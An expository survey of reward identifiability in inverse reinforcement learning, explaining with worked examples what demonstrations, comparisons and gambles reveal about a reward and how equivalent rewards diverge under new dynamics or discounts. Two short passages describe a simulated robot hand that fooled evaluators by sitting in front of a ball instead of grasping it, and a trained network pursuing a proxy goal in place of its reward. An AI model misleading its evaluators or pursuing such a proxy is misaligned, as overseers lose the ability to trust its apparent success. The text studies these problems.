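When nobody has written down a reward function, a learner can try to infer it from what a person does or says. The person might demonstrate a task, score attempts at it, or say which of two attempts is better. Inferring the reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

More data can't distinguish between rewards that would produce exactly the same data. Suppose someone always takes the detour in the A–B example. The reward for "direct" could be 5 or −500, and a million more demonstrations wouldn't narrow it down. A better algorithm wouldn't help either, because the ambiguity comes from the source of the data.

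Skalse and colleagues worked out what ambiguity about the reward remains for the most common data sources. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and knows both the environment and how the person turns a reward into choices.

### Demonstrations

A person who always acts optimally shows only which actions are best. Their behaviour therefore determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, a very large class that includes replacing the reward with one that gives 0 for optimal actions and −1 for the rest. Even this requires the person to take every optimal action some of the time. If two actions tie and the person always picks the same one, an observer can't tell that the other is just as good. An observer who sees only trajectories also learns very little about states the person never visits, where the rewards can be almost anything that doesn't make those states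 worth visiting.

A less reliable demonstrator can reveal more. Suppose the person chooses better actions more often, according to the rule

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. At A, the detour has a Q-value of 5.4 and the direct route has 5. With $\beta = 1$ the person takes the detour 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ they take it 88% of the time. An observer who knows $\beta$ can run the calculation backwards:

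$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 60:40 split therefore implies that the detour is better by about 0.4. If a person never takes the direct route, we can infer only that the detour is better, not by how much.

This rule has two common versions. A Boltzmann-rational person uses the optimal Q-function, which assumes they will make no mistakes later. A maximum-entropy person maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, and their Q-function includes the bonuses still to come. Skalse and colleagues prove that both policies determine the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. The policy reveals only the gaps between Q-values in the same state. If two rewards give the same gaps, their Q-functions differ only by a constant in each state, which potential shaping can remove. The Q-functions are then equal,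 so any remaining difference between the rewards is successor redistribution.

Scaling isn't on the list because the observer knows $\beta$. Otherwise, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ would give the same policy.

Economists reached the same result from a different model. In it, the person always takes the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random private shock that the observer can't see. For one particular distribution of shocks, the person's choices have exactly the probabilities of the maximum-entropy policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent, and credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with establishing the ambiguity in 2002. (In this model the reward depends only on the state and the action, so there is nothing to redistribute between next states, and only potential shaping is left.)

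Economists remedy this by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is "replace the engine", whose cost is part of the model. In the A–B example, we could set the reward to 0 for "direct" and for the only action at B. Given the observed gap, the detour's Q-value must then be 0.4. B now has a value of 0, so the step from A to B must have a reward of 0.4. Potential shaping with potentials of 5 at A and 6 at B turns the original rewards of 5, 0 and 6 into these rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.

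Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. For the same reason, no behaviour could show that the anchor is wrong. The result can't be used as evidence that the direct route is worthless to the person, because that was already assumed.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid such an assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learned policy. The classifier's score is the sum of a state reward and a shaping term, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that a perfectly trained score equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action, which the expert's policy already gives. Recovering the reward from that score requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, enough connections between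 the states (with data that cover them), and training that reaches the exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

Most of these theorems assume finitely many states, but a robot arm's position varies continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to a very general class of state and action spaces that includes continuous ones. It assumes a task with a fixed number of steps, bounded rewards and an entropy bonus. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the paper shows that the squared error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. It measures this error by how much it affects the fit to the demonstrations, so an error that leaves the policy unchanged counts as zero. The result therefore describes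 how fast the learner finds the right equivalence class, but doesn't identify the true reward within that class.

### Scores, comparisons and gambles

People can also judge behaviour without demonstrating it. If someone reports the exact return of every trajectory from the starting states, the learner knows that the detour returns 5.4, but not whether its two steps had rewards of 0 and 6 or of 9 and −4. On the transitions that the agent can reach, the reward functions that fit these reports differ only by potential shaping with a potential of zero at the starting states.

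Exact scores are hard to give, so a popular alternative is to show a person two clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model of the answers resembles the rule for noisy demonstrations:

$$P(\text{clip 2 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,G_2)}{\exp(\beta\,G_1) + \exp(\beta\,G_2)},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the clips. The logarithm of the odds is $\beta(G_2 - G_1)$, so an observer who knows $\beta$ can work out the difference in returns from how often the person prefers each clip.

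If the comparisons include clips of every length, they determine the reward of every transition that can happen. This is because comparing a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of 0, reveals that step's reward. If the person compares only whole trajectories from the starting states, potential shaping can again change the reward without changing the comparisons, provided that all starting states have the same potential. Otherwise, shaping would change the comparisons between trajectories whose starting states have different potentials.

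In practice, nobody asks a person to compare a clip with nothing. If every clip has the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparisons. In the A–B example, comparisons between single steps would therefore not reveal whether someone had subtracted 1 from every reward, even though that change makes the direct route best. So the strong theorem about clips relies on a variety of clips that a real data set may lack. Skalse and colleagues leave open the effect of limits on clip length.

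Under this model, error-free comparisons reveal less about a reward than noisy ones. Suppose a learner must determine whether three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. The table shows what a person would choose in each case, with $\beta = 1$ for the noisy choices.

| Choice | Worth 0, 1, 3 | Worth 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two outcomes, without errors | The better one | The better one |
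| Middle or worst, with noise | Middle, 73% of the time | Middle, 88% of the time |
| Best or middle, with noise | Best, 88% of the time | Best, 73% of the time |
| Middle, or an even gamble on best and worst | The gamble (1.5 against 1) | Middle (2 against 1.5) |

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both cases. Mistakes are more common when outcomes are closer in value, so noisy comparisons distinguish the two cases.

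The difference matters when the environment involves chance. Suppose one button always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. The second button is better if the middle outcome is worth 1, and the first is better if it is worth 2. Even unlimited error-free comparisons wouldn't be enough to determine which button to press.

Sometimes error-free comparisons do reveal the sizes of rewards, because rewards can add up within a clip. Suppose the best outcome is worth 3 and the middle outcome is worth either 1 or 2. If the middle outcome can happen twice in a row, with a discount of 0.9, the two together are worth either 1.9 or 3.8, so comparing them with a single best outcome shows which value is correct. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of clips leave only the scale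 of the reward open in some environments, but in others allow any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they prove that scaling and some potential shaping always remain possible, but they don't determine which other changes do.

The advantage of noise depends on its exact form. If a person gets 10% of comparisons wrong regardless of the size of the difference, their answers reveal only the order. Even with the right kind of noise, the learner needs many repeats of the same comparison to estimate how often the person errs. With $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 20, the person would make a mistake about twice in a billion comparisons, so any realistic data set would look error-free.

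Asking a person to choose between gambles is a more direct way to learn the sizes. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, these choices determine the returns up to a positive scale and a constant. Skalse and colleagues show that they therefore determine the reward except for positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach. The method works even if the person makes no mistakes, but it requires them to weigh probabilities as the theorem assumes.

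### Which data are enough for which use

Ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand. Let $f$ be the data source and $g$ the use. The source is sufficient for the use when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. In other words, each equivalence class of the source has to lie inside a single class of the use. With two buttons, someone who knows by how much left beats right can work out which button is best, because each line parallel to the diagonal lies on one side of it (or is the diagonal itself). The reverse doesn't work, because half of the plane contains many such lines.

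The table applies this test to two uses: finding a best policy from the starting states and ranking all policies. Both uses are in the environment where the data came from. The table leaves out the rewards of transitions that the agent can't reach.

| Data | What they leave open | Best policy? | Ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Not always |
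| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy, known $\beta$ | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, zero at starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, known $\beta$ | Potential shaping, equal at starting states | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of every length, known $\beta$ | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
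| Error-free comparisons | At least positive scaling, often more | Not always | Not always |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Positive scaling, and potential shaping equal at starting states | Yes | Yes |

The same test can be used to compare two data sources. If every class of one source lies inside a class of the other, the first source is at least as informative. This is a partial order, so some pairs of sources can't be ranked.

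If two rewards have the same Q-function, anything we calculate from that Q-function will also be the same for both. Successor redistribution doesn't change the Q-function, so it doesn't change the advantages, policies or demonstrations that follow from it either.

Returns and Q-functions each reveal something about a reward that the other doesn't. Returns distinguish a ticket that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability from one that always pays 5, but the Q-function is the same for both. Rewards of 0 and 6 on the detour give the same return as rewards of 9 and −4, but the Q-value at B is 6 in the first case and −4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources like these always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

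In this case, the combination determines every reward that the agent can receive. Any remaining change would have to be potential shaping that averages to zero after every action, so that $\Phi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$ in every reachable state. The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ over these states would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $\Phi$ must be zero in all of them.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

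The theorems about noisy behaviour require an exact formula for the person's mistakes. A weaker assumption is a limit on how bad the mistakes are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best policy, and keep every reward consistent with all the limits.

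Even a poor demonstrator can narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose a machine has three buttons whose rewards are at least 0 and add up to 1. One demonstrator always presses the left button and loses at most 0.1 per step compared with the best button. Rewards of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) both fit. A second demonstrator always presses the middle button and loses at most 0.3 per step. This rules out (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), under which the second demonstrator would lose 0.4, but not (0.45, 0.5, 0.05).

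Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of rewards, and that the set strictly shrinks when a new demonstrator spends enough time on untried actions and has a low enough limit. If some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and the limits are small, the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under every reward in the set. A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together exclude every reward under which the truly optimal policy would perform badly. A learner who has never seen that policy can't check this condition directly.

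The inference also depends on the stated limits being true, since the learner may reject the correct reward if a demonstrator is worse than stated. No number of demonstrators can rule out the reward that gives 1/3 to every button, because under it nobody loses anything. Kim and colleagues treat such uninformative rewards as a separate problem.

Another approach is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that when an agent moves from A to B, it might like B or dislike A. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. For a maximum-entropy policy with $\beta = 1$, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

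$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(S')\big],$$

where $\nu_t(s)$ can be any number for each state and time, except that it is zero at the end. Setting every $\nu$ to zero gives a reward that is just the logarithm of the policy, so it explains the behaviour only by repeating it.

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour and starting a new period when none can. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, but for that they use an approximation. Neither method shows that the person's real reward is simple. Several rewards can also tie for the fewest changes. In a task with only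 one step, for instance, every reward that fits changes zero times, so preferring fewer changes doesn't help choose between them.

Sometimes the learner can choose what to observe. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. Suppose a ranger patrols the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. One poacher gets 4 in an area without a patrol and 0 in an area with one. Another gets 2 wherever they hunt. If the ranger splits patrols evenly, both areas are worth 2 on average to either poacher, so both hunt equally often in each. If the ranger always patrols the north, the first poacher moves south and the second doesn't. The ranger could watch a poacher respond to the even split forever without learning how that poacher would respond if the patrol were always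 in the north.

In this example, a different patrol would have let the leader tell the poachers apart, but Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single policy is enough. Whichever policy the leader sticks to, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive amount with probability greater than one half, even with unlimited data. They therefore let the leader vary its policy to get informative responses. The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ observations, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the follower makes mistakes according to the same exponential rule as a maximum-entropy demonstrator.

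### When nobody knows how the person decides

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the person's decision rule, or at least a limit on the person's mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner has to infer both the reward and the planner from the policy alone.

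In the A–B example, at least three explanations fit a person who always takes the detour:

- A rational planner has the reward $R$. The detour returns 5.4 and the direct route returns 5, so the planner picks the detour because it is higher.
- An anti-rational planner has the reward $-R$. The routes now return −5.4 and −5, and the planner picks the detour because it is lower.
- An indifferent planner takes the detour whatever the reward is, so the reward could be anything.

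Moving the person to new environments doesn't separate the first two, because minimizing $-R$ is always the same as maximizing $R$. The same ambiguity exists for people who make mistakes. For any planner, we can define another that flips the sign of the reward and then acts as the first would. In the formula for comparisons, $\beta$ and the returns appear only as a product, so changing the sign of both fits every answer equally well. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, which the comparisons themselves can't confirm.

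This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the person will do, since all three explanations give the same policy. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the person by increasing their reward, because whatever increases $R$ decreases $-R$.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out contrived ones such as the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any such program into a program for the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. We can also turn a program for the policy into an explanation by adding an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy, or an instruction to reward whatever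 the policy does and then maximise that reward. Explanations built this way are at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

These empty explanations are therefore never more than a fixed amount longer than the simplest one. The true explanation may be much longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Even if the true explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would be longer by only a couple of minus signs.

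One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in notion of a fallible person pursuing goals, the true explanation might be shorter than the empty ones. That is correct, but whoever chose that language would have put in the assumption that the data couldn't supply. (Shehab and colleagues can use simplicity to narrow the set of rewards because they hold the decision rule fixed.)

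Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which behaviour reflects a preference and which is a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. If someone plays chess badly, we assume that they are trying to win and making mistakes, rather than trying to lose and doing it badly. We could also study a person's mistakes on tasks where we know the goal, and use them to interpret the person's behaviour elsewhere. This assumes that the person adopted the goal we gave them and makes decisions in the same way on both kinds of task. These assumptions are reasonable for many purposes and much weaker than perfect rationality, but we can't derive them from the behaviour.

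### Models of what the person believes

Many mistakes come from false beliefs, which a learner may be able to model separately. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that ignored this false belief would conclude from their approval that they liked to see the hand in front of the ball, while one that accounted for it would conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

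Lang and Forré describe each trajectory by a list of features, and assume that its return is a weighted sum of them. The person's feedback uses the same weights, but applies them to the features that the person believes are present. If $\lambda$ lists the true features of a trajectory, $\epsilon$ lists the believed features, and $w$ lists the weights, then

$$\text{return} = \lambda \cdot w, \qquad \text{feedback} = \epsilon \cdot w.$$

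The learner knows both lists of features and has to find the weights, or at least enough about them to calculate the returns.

Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near the ball". An evaluator sees the misleading video, believes that both are present, and gives a score of 10. The two features' weights must then add up to 10, but the learner can't determine how much belongs to each. The hand was really only near the ball, so the true return is the weight on that feature, which could be anything. Now suppose the evaluator sees a similar attempt from the side, correctly believes that the hand is only near the ball, and gives a score of 1. The weights are then 9 for grasping and 1 for being near, so the misleading attempt has a true return of 1, although the evaluator gave it a 10.

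In general, the ambiguity in the returns disappears when the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person believed on some occasion. The person can misjudge some trajectories, as long as their beliefs are varied enough and the learner knows what those beliefs were.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that an exact model of someone's beliefs is unrealistic, since we don't even have a list of the features people use. They show that a looser model can take its place if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows, and if feedback still determines the returns within it. Making the model more flexible helps meet the first condition but usually leaves more ambiguity, which makes the second harder to meet. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary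 and untested.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to belief models. An evaluator who approves of the misleading video might want the ball grasped and wrongly believe that it was, or might understand what happened and like the hand where it is. The approval is the same in both cases, so the learner needs other evidence about what the evaluator believed.

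## When equivalent rewards stop being equivalent

A reward learned from noisy demonstrations can be good enough to rank policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but people often want to use it elsewhere. An engineer might learn a reward in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong and then train a real robot with it, or give the robot a different discount from the demonstrator's. Two rewards that were interchangeable in the original setting can make different actions optimal in the new one.

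### New odds

Suppose a gamble has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function assigns 4 to each outcome, and another assigns 8 to the first and 0 to the second. The expected reward is 4 in both cases, so the two functions differ only by successor redistribution, and no demonstration with these odds can distinguish them. If the agent could take a sure 3 instead, the gamble would be the better choice under both functions. If the chance of the first outcome then falls to 0.1, the gamble's expected reward is still 4 under the first function but only $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$ under the second, where the sure 3 is now the better choice.

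Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far apart such rewards can move. Pick any number you like for the gamble's expected reward under the new odds, and call it $L$. Some reward function gives exactly $L$ under the new odds and still gives 4 under the old ones. Its two payments $x$ and $y$ only have to satisfy

$$0.5x + 0.5y = 4, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = L.$$

These equations always have a solution, because two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of each other. For $L = 100$ the payments are −116 and 124, and for $L = -100$ they are 134 and −126. The theorem covers all states and actions at once. Wherever the probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value under the new ones.

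Even a tiny change in the odds is enough. If they move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51, payments of −4796 and 4804 make the gamble worth 100. Skalse and Abate show that if the odds differ for even one action, some of the rewards that fit the old data are as far apart as possible in the new environment, on a distance scale from 0 to 1.

These worst cases rely on enormous rewards. If every payment lies between −10 and 10, the gamble must be worth between 3.88 and 4.12 after the small change in odds. After the large change it could be worth anything from −0.8 to 8.8, so we can no longer tell from the bound whether to take the sure 3.

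The theorem applies to anything calculated from a Q-function, including all the standard kinds of demonstration. Comparisons of trajectories can distinguish these equivalent rewards, but they provide no information about transitions that previously had zero probability and are now possible.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

Successor redistribution is impossible when the reward ignores the next state, and Skalse and colleagues note that the Q-function then determines the reward completely.

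Demonstrations don't determine the reward, because they reveal only the gaps between Q-values. Suppose that winning a gamble leads to a state where a person collects a prize of 10, and losing leads to one where they collect nothing. With a discount of 0.9 and even odds, the gamble is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$. Someone who prefers the gamble to a sure 3 might want the prize, or they might not care about the prize but enjoy gambling, with a reward of 4.5 for the act itself. If the chance of winning falls to 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.9 to the first person and still 4.5 to the second.

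Potential shaping connects these two explanations, with a potential of 10 in the winning state and 0 elsewhere. If the reward could depend on the next state, shaping would add 9 for winning and 0 for losing, and the rewards would stay equivalent under the new odds. Because the reward ignores the next state, shaping has to add the average, 4.5, which is correct only for the old odds.

### A different discount

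Potential shaping contains the discount in its formula, so it is safe only for the discount it was designed for. In the A–B example, the original rewards were 5 for "direct", 0 for "detour" and 6 for the step from B to the end. Shaping them for a discount of 0.9 gave 5, 9 and −4. Now lower the agent's discount to 0.8:

| Rewards | Direct | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | $0 + 0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ | Direct |
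| Shaped for 0.9 | 5 | $9 + 0.8 \times (-4) = 5.8$ | Detour |

To see where the extra value comes from, we can split the old shaping term in two:

$$0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(0.8\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + 0.1\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is correct shaping for the new discount, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest is a bonus for arriving in a state with a high potential. B has a potential of 10, so the detour gains 1.

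A smaller change in the discount gives a smaller bonus, but a larger potential can offset this. If the discount moves from 0.9 to 0.89 and B has a potential of 1000, the detour gains 10. Skalse and Abate prove that data that can't rule out potential shaping can't guarantee the right policy at any other discount if, in at least one state, the agent's choice affects where it goes next. In this example, even exact scores at a discount of 0.9 wouldn't help, because the shaping leaves them unchanged.

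### How the agent learns

Even with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount, two rewards with the same best policy can lead an agent to different behaviour if it hasn't finished learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step it calculates the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards removing it.

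Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards. The other receives the original rewards, but its initial estimates are higher by the potential of each state. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step. The table shows the errors in the A–B example when the first learner's estimates all start at 0:

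| Step | Shaped rewards, estimates start at 0 | Original rewards, estimate at B starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | $9 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 9$ | $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ |
| B to end | $-4 + 0 - 0 = -4$ | $6 + 0 - 10 = -4$ |
| A to end | $5 + 0 - 0 = 5$ | $5 + 0 - 0 = 5$ |

In any given state, the two learners' estimates always differ by the same amount for every action. So if a learner chooses actions using only the gaps between its own estimates, as most do, the potential's only effect is to set the learner's first guess about how good each state is.

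A learner's first guesses can affect its policy early in training. Suppose each update removes half of the error, and an ordinary learner uses the original rewards and starts with every value at 0. After the three steps in the table, the shaped learner values the detour at 4.5 and the direct route at 2.5. The ordinary learner also values the direct route at 2.5, but it values the detour at 0 because it took the detour while its value for B was still 0. If training stops here, the two rewards have produced different policies. If training continues but the ordinary learner always takes the action it values most, it will never try the detour again.

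Wiewiora warns that a bad potential can therefore make learning very slow. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high enough initial estimates keep this time polynomial.

Even when the potential is the optimal value function, shaping can work poorly with some initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines shaping with this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. In the A–B example, it changes the reward for "detour" to 0 and the reward for "direct" to −0.4. If all the estimates start at 0, taking the detour doesn't raise its estimate, so it stays tied with every action the agent hasn't tried. If they start between −0.4 and 0, the detour's estimate rises as soon as the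 agent tries it.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely the equivalence between shaping and initial estimates holds. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict, since the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. This is less of a problem for learners that choose actions by the gaps between their estimates, because both learners have the same probabilities for the next action at every step and so are equally likely to have any given sequence of experiences. But Wiewiora's proof is for learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, and the 2025 paper also cites proofs that some kinds of shaping speed up learners that build a model of the environment.

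The way reward enters learning also limits what we can conclude about the finished agent. In Q-learning, the reward appears only in the error that changes the estimates. When we train a neural network by reinforcement, rewards determine how its weights change, but the finished network computes its actions from its weights and input. So the network need not have the reward as its goal. Suppose the exit of every training maze is in the top right corner, and the agent gets a reward for reaching it. A network that heads for the exit and a network that heads for the top right corner earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour either one. They would behave differently in a maze with the exit somewhere else. This argument doesn't rule out a network that pursues its reward, but it does mean that proving two rewards have the same optimal policies doesn't prove that training on them produces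 agents with the same goals.

### Watching people in several environments

The sensitivity to dynamics and discounts also suggests a way to tell equivalent rewards apart. If two rewards predict the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, we can observe the person in both.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments. They assume that the person acts optimally, that the reward depends only on the state, and that trajectories are infinite. Under these assumptions, no experiment can distinguish a reward from the same reward multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, and a constant reward is consistent with anything the person does. They regard the scale and the constant as a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They show that a learner who can choose any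 dynamics can remove the rest of the ambiguity with a logarithmic number of experiments.

So few experiments are needed because each one halves the range in which a state's reward could lie. We set the best state's reward to 1 and the worst state's to 0. To find the reward of a third state, we build an environment with two actions. One leads permanently to that state, and the other leads permanently to the best state with probability 0.5 and to the worst otherwise. The person's choice shows whether the unknown reward is above or below 0.5. If it is above, the next experiment uses a probability of 0.75, and so on. Ten choices locate the reward to within about a thousandth.

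A learner often can't choose the environment. When it can choose from a restricted set, Amin and Singh show that picking the most informative environment at each turn is close to the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person gives a demonstration whenever the agent's choice is worse than their own would have been, and the agent tries to keep these surprises few.

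### When two settings are enough

If the demonstrator makes mistakes in a known way, two environments are often enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies maximum-entropy demonstrators whose reward depends on the state and the action. As in Shehab and colleagues' formula, a single policy determines the reward except for one free number in each state, which is the demonstrator's value function at that state.

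If someone else has the same reward but a different discount or different dynamics, their policy gives a second formula for that reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, setting the two formulas equal gives 40 linear equations for 20 unknown values.

The A–B example shows how this works. With $\beta = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, the person's choices imply that the detour is better by 0.4, as before. With a discount of 0.8 they take it 45% of the time, so it is worse by 0.2. Writing $r$ for the unknown rewards, and assuming that nothing more happens after the end, we have

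$$r_{\text{detour}} + 0.9\,r_B - r_{\text{direct}} = 0.4, \qquad r_{\text{detour}} + 0.8\,r_B - r_{\text{direct}} = -0.2.$$

Subtracting gives $0.1\,r_B = 0.6$, so B's reward is 6, and the reward for "detour" must be 5 lower than the reward for "direct". With a discount of 0.8, the shaped rewards of 5, 9 and −4 no longer fit, because they predict that the person takes the detour 69% of the time.

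A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount. If the person has time for only one step, the detour is worse by 5. With two steps, it is better by 0.4, so the discounted reward at B must be 5.4. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline in a single environment can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows the final reward, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through all the states.

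For two environments, Cao and colleagues state a condition that is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

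$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. There are $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values, one for each state in each environment, and we subtract 1 because the constant cannot be determined from any behaviour.

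If only the discount differs, whether the condition holds depends on how much the actions differ in where they lead. The A–B example fails the condition because the agent has a choice only at A. We could add 100 to the rewards of both actions there without changing behavior, since the agent never returns to A.

These theorems assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, we also have to undo successor redistribution. For a gamble with two outcomes, the expected rewards under two different sets of odds are enough to determine both payments. For example, if the expected reward is 4 at even odds and 0.8 when the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the payments are 8 and 0. With ten outcomes, we would need ten sufficiently different sets of odds.

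Small errors in the data can also become large errors in the reward. In the A–B calculation we divided by 0.1, the difference between the discounts, so an error of 0.05 in one of the observed gaps changes B's reward by 0.5. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error would change it by 5. Rolland and colleagues note that the rank is very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, and give a stricter test to use when the learner has only estimates of them.

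### Predicting behaviour without finding the reward

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many demonstrators we observe. Suppose the weather affects a farmer's options, but the farmer can't affect the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change any of the farmer's decisions, whatever the climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state changes on its own like this, no number of demonstrators is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant.

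This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the farmer's choices in a new climate. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this weaker aim. It tests whether a demonstrator in the new environment would add any information about the reward. If the demonstrator would add none, every reward that fits the old data gives the right policy in the new environment. In the A–B example, two discounts are enough to predict the choice at every other discount, because the detour's advantage is $6\gamma - 5$ whatever we add to both rewards at A.

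They tested both conditions on simulated demonstrators. In the table's investment model, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random.

| Environment | Rank found | Rank needed to find the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 18 states | 35 in all 100 trials | 35 | Reward found up to a constant |
| Investment model, 400 states | 552 | 799 | Reward not found, but behaviour predicted in a third environment |
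| Same model, reward built from 3 known features | 803 | 803 | Reward found exactly |

In the third row, the learner knows that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment. A nonzero constant can't be written as such a sum, so even the ambiguity about the constant disappears.

On a grid where wind pushed the agent, four demonstrators with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern, though the learned reward still differed from the true one. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

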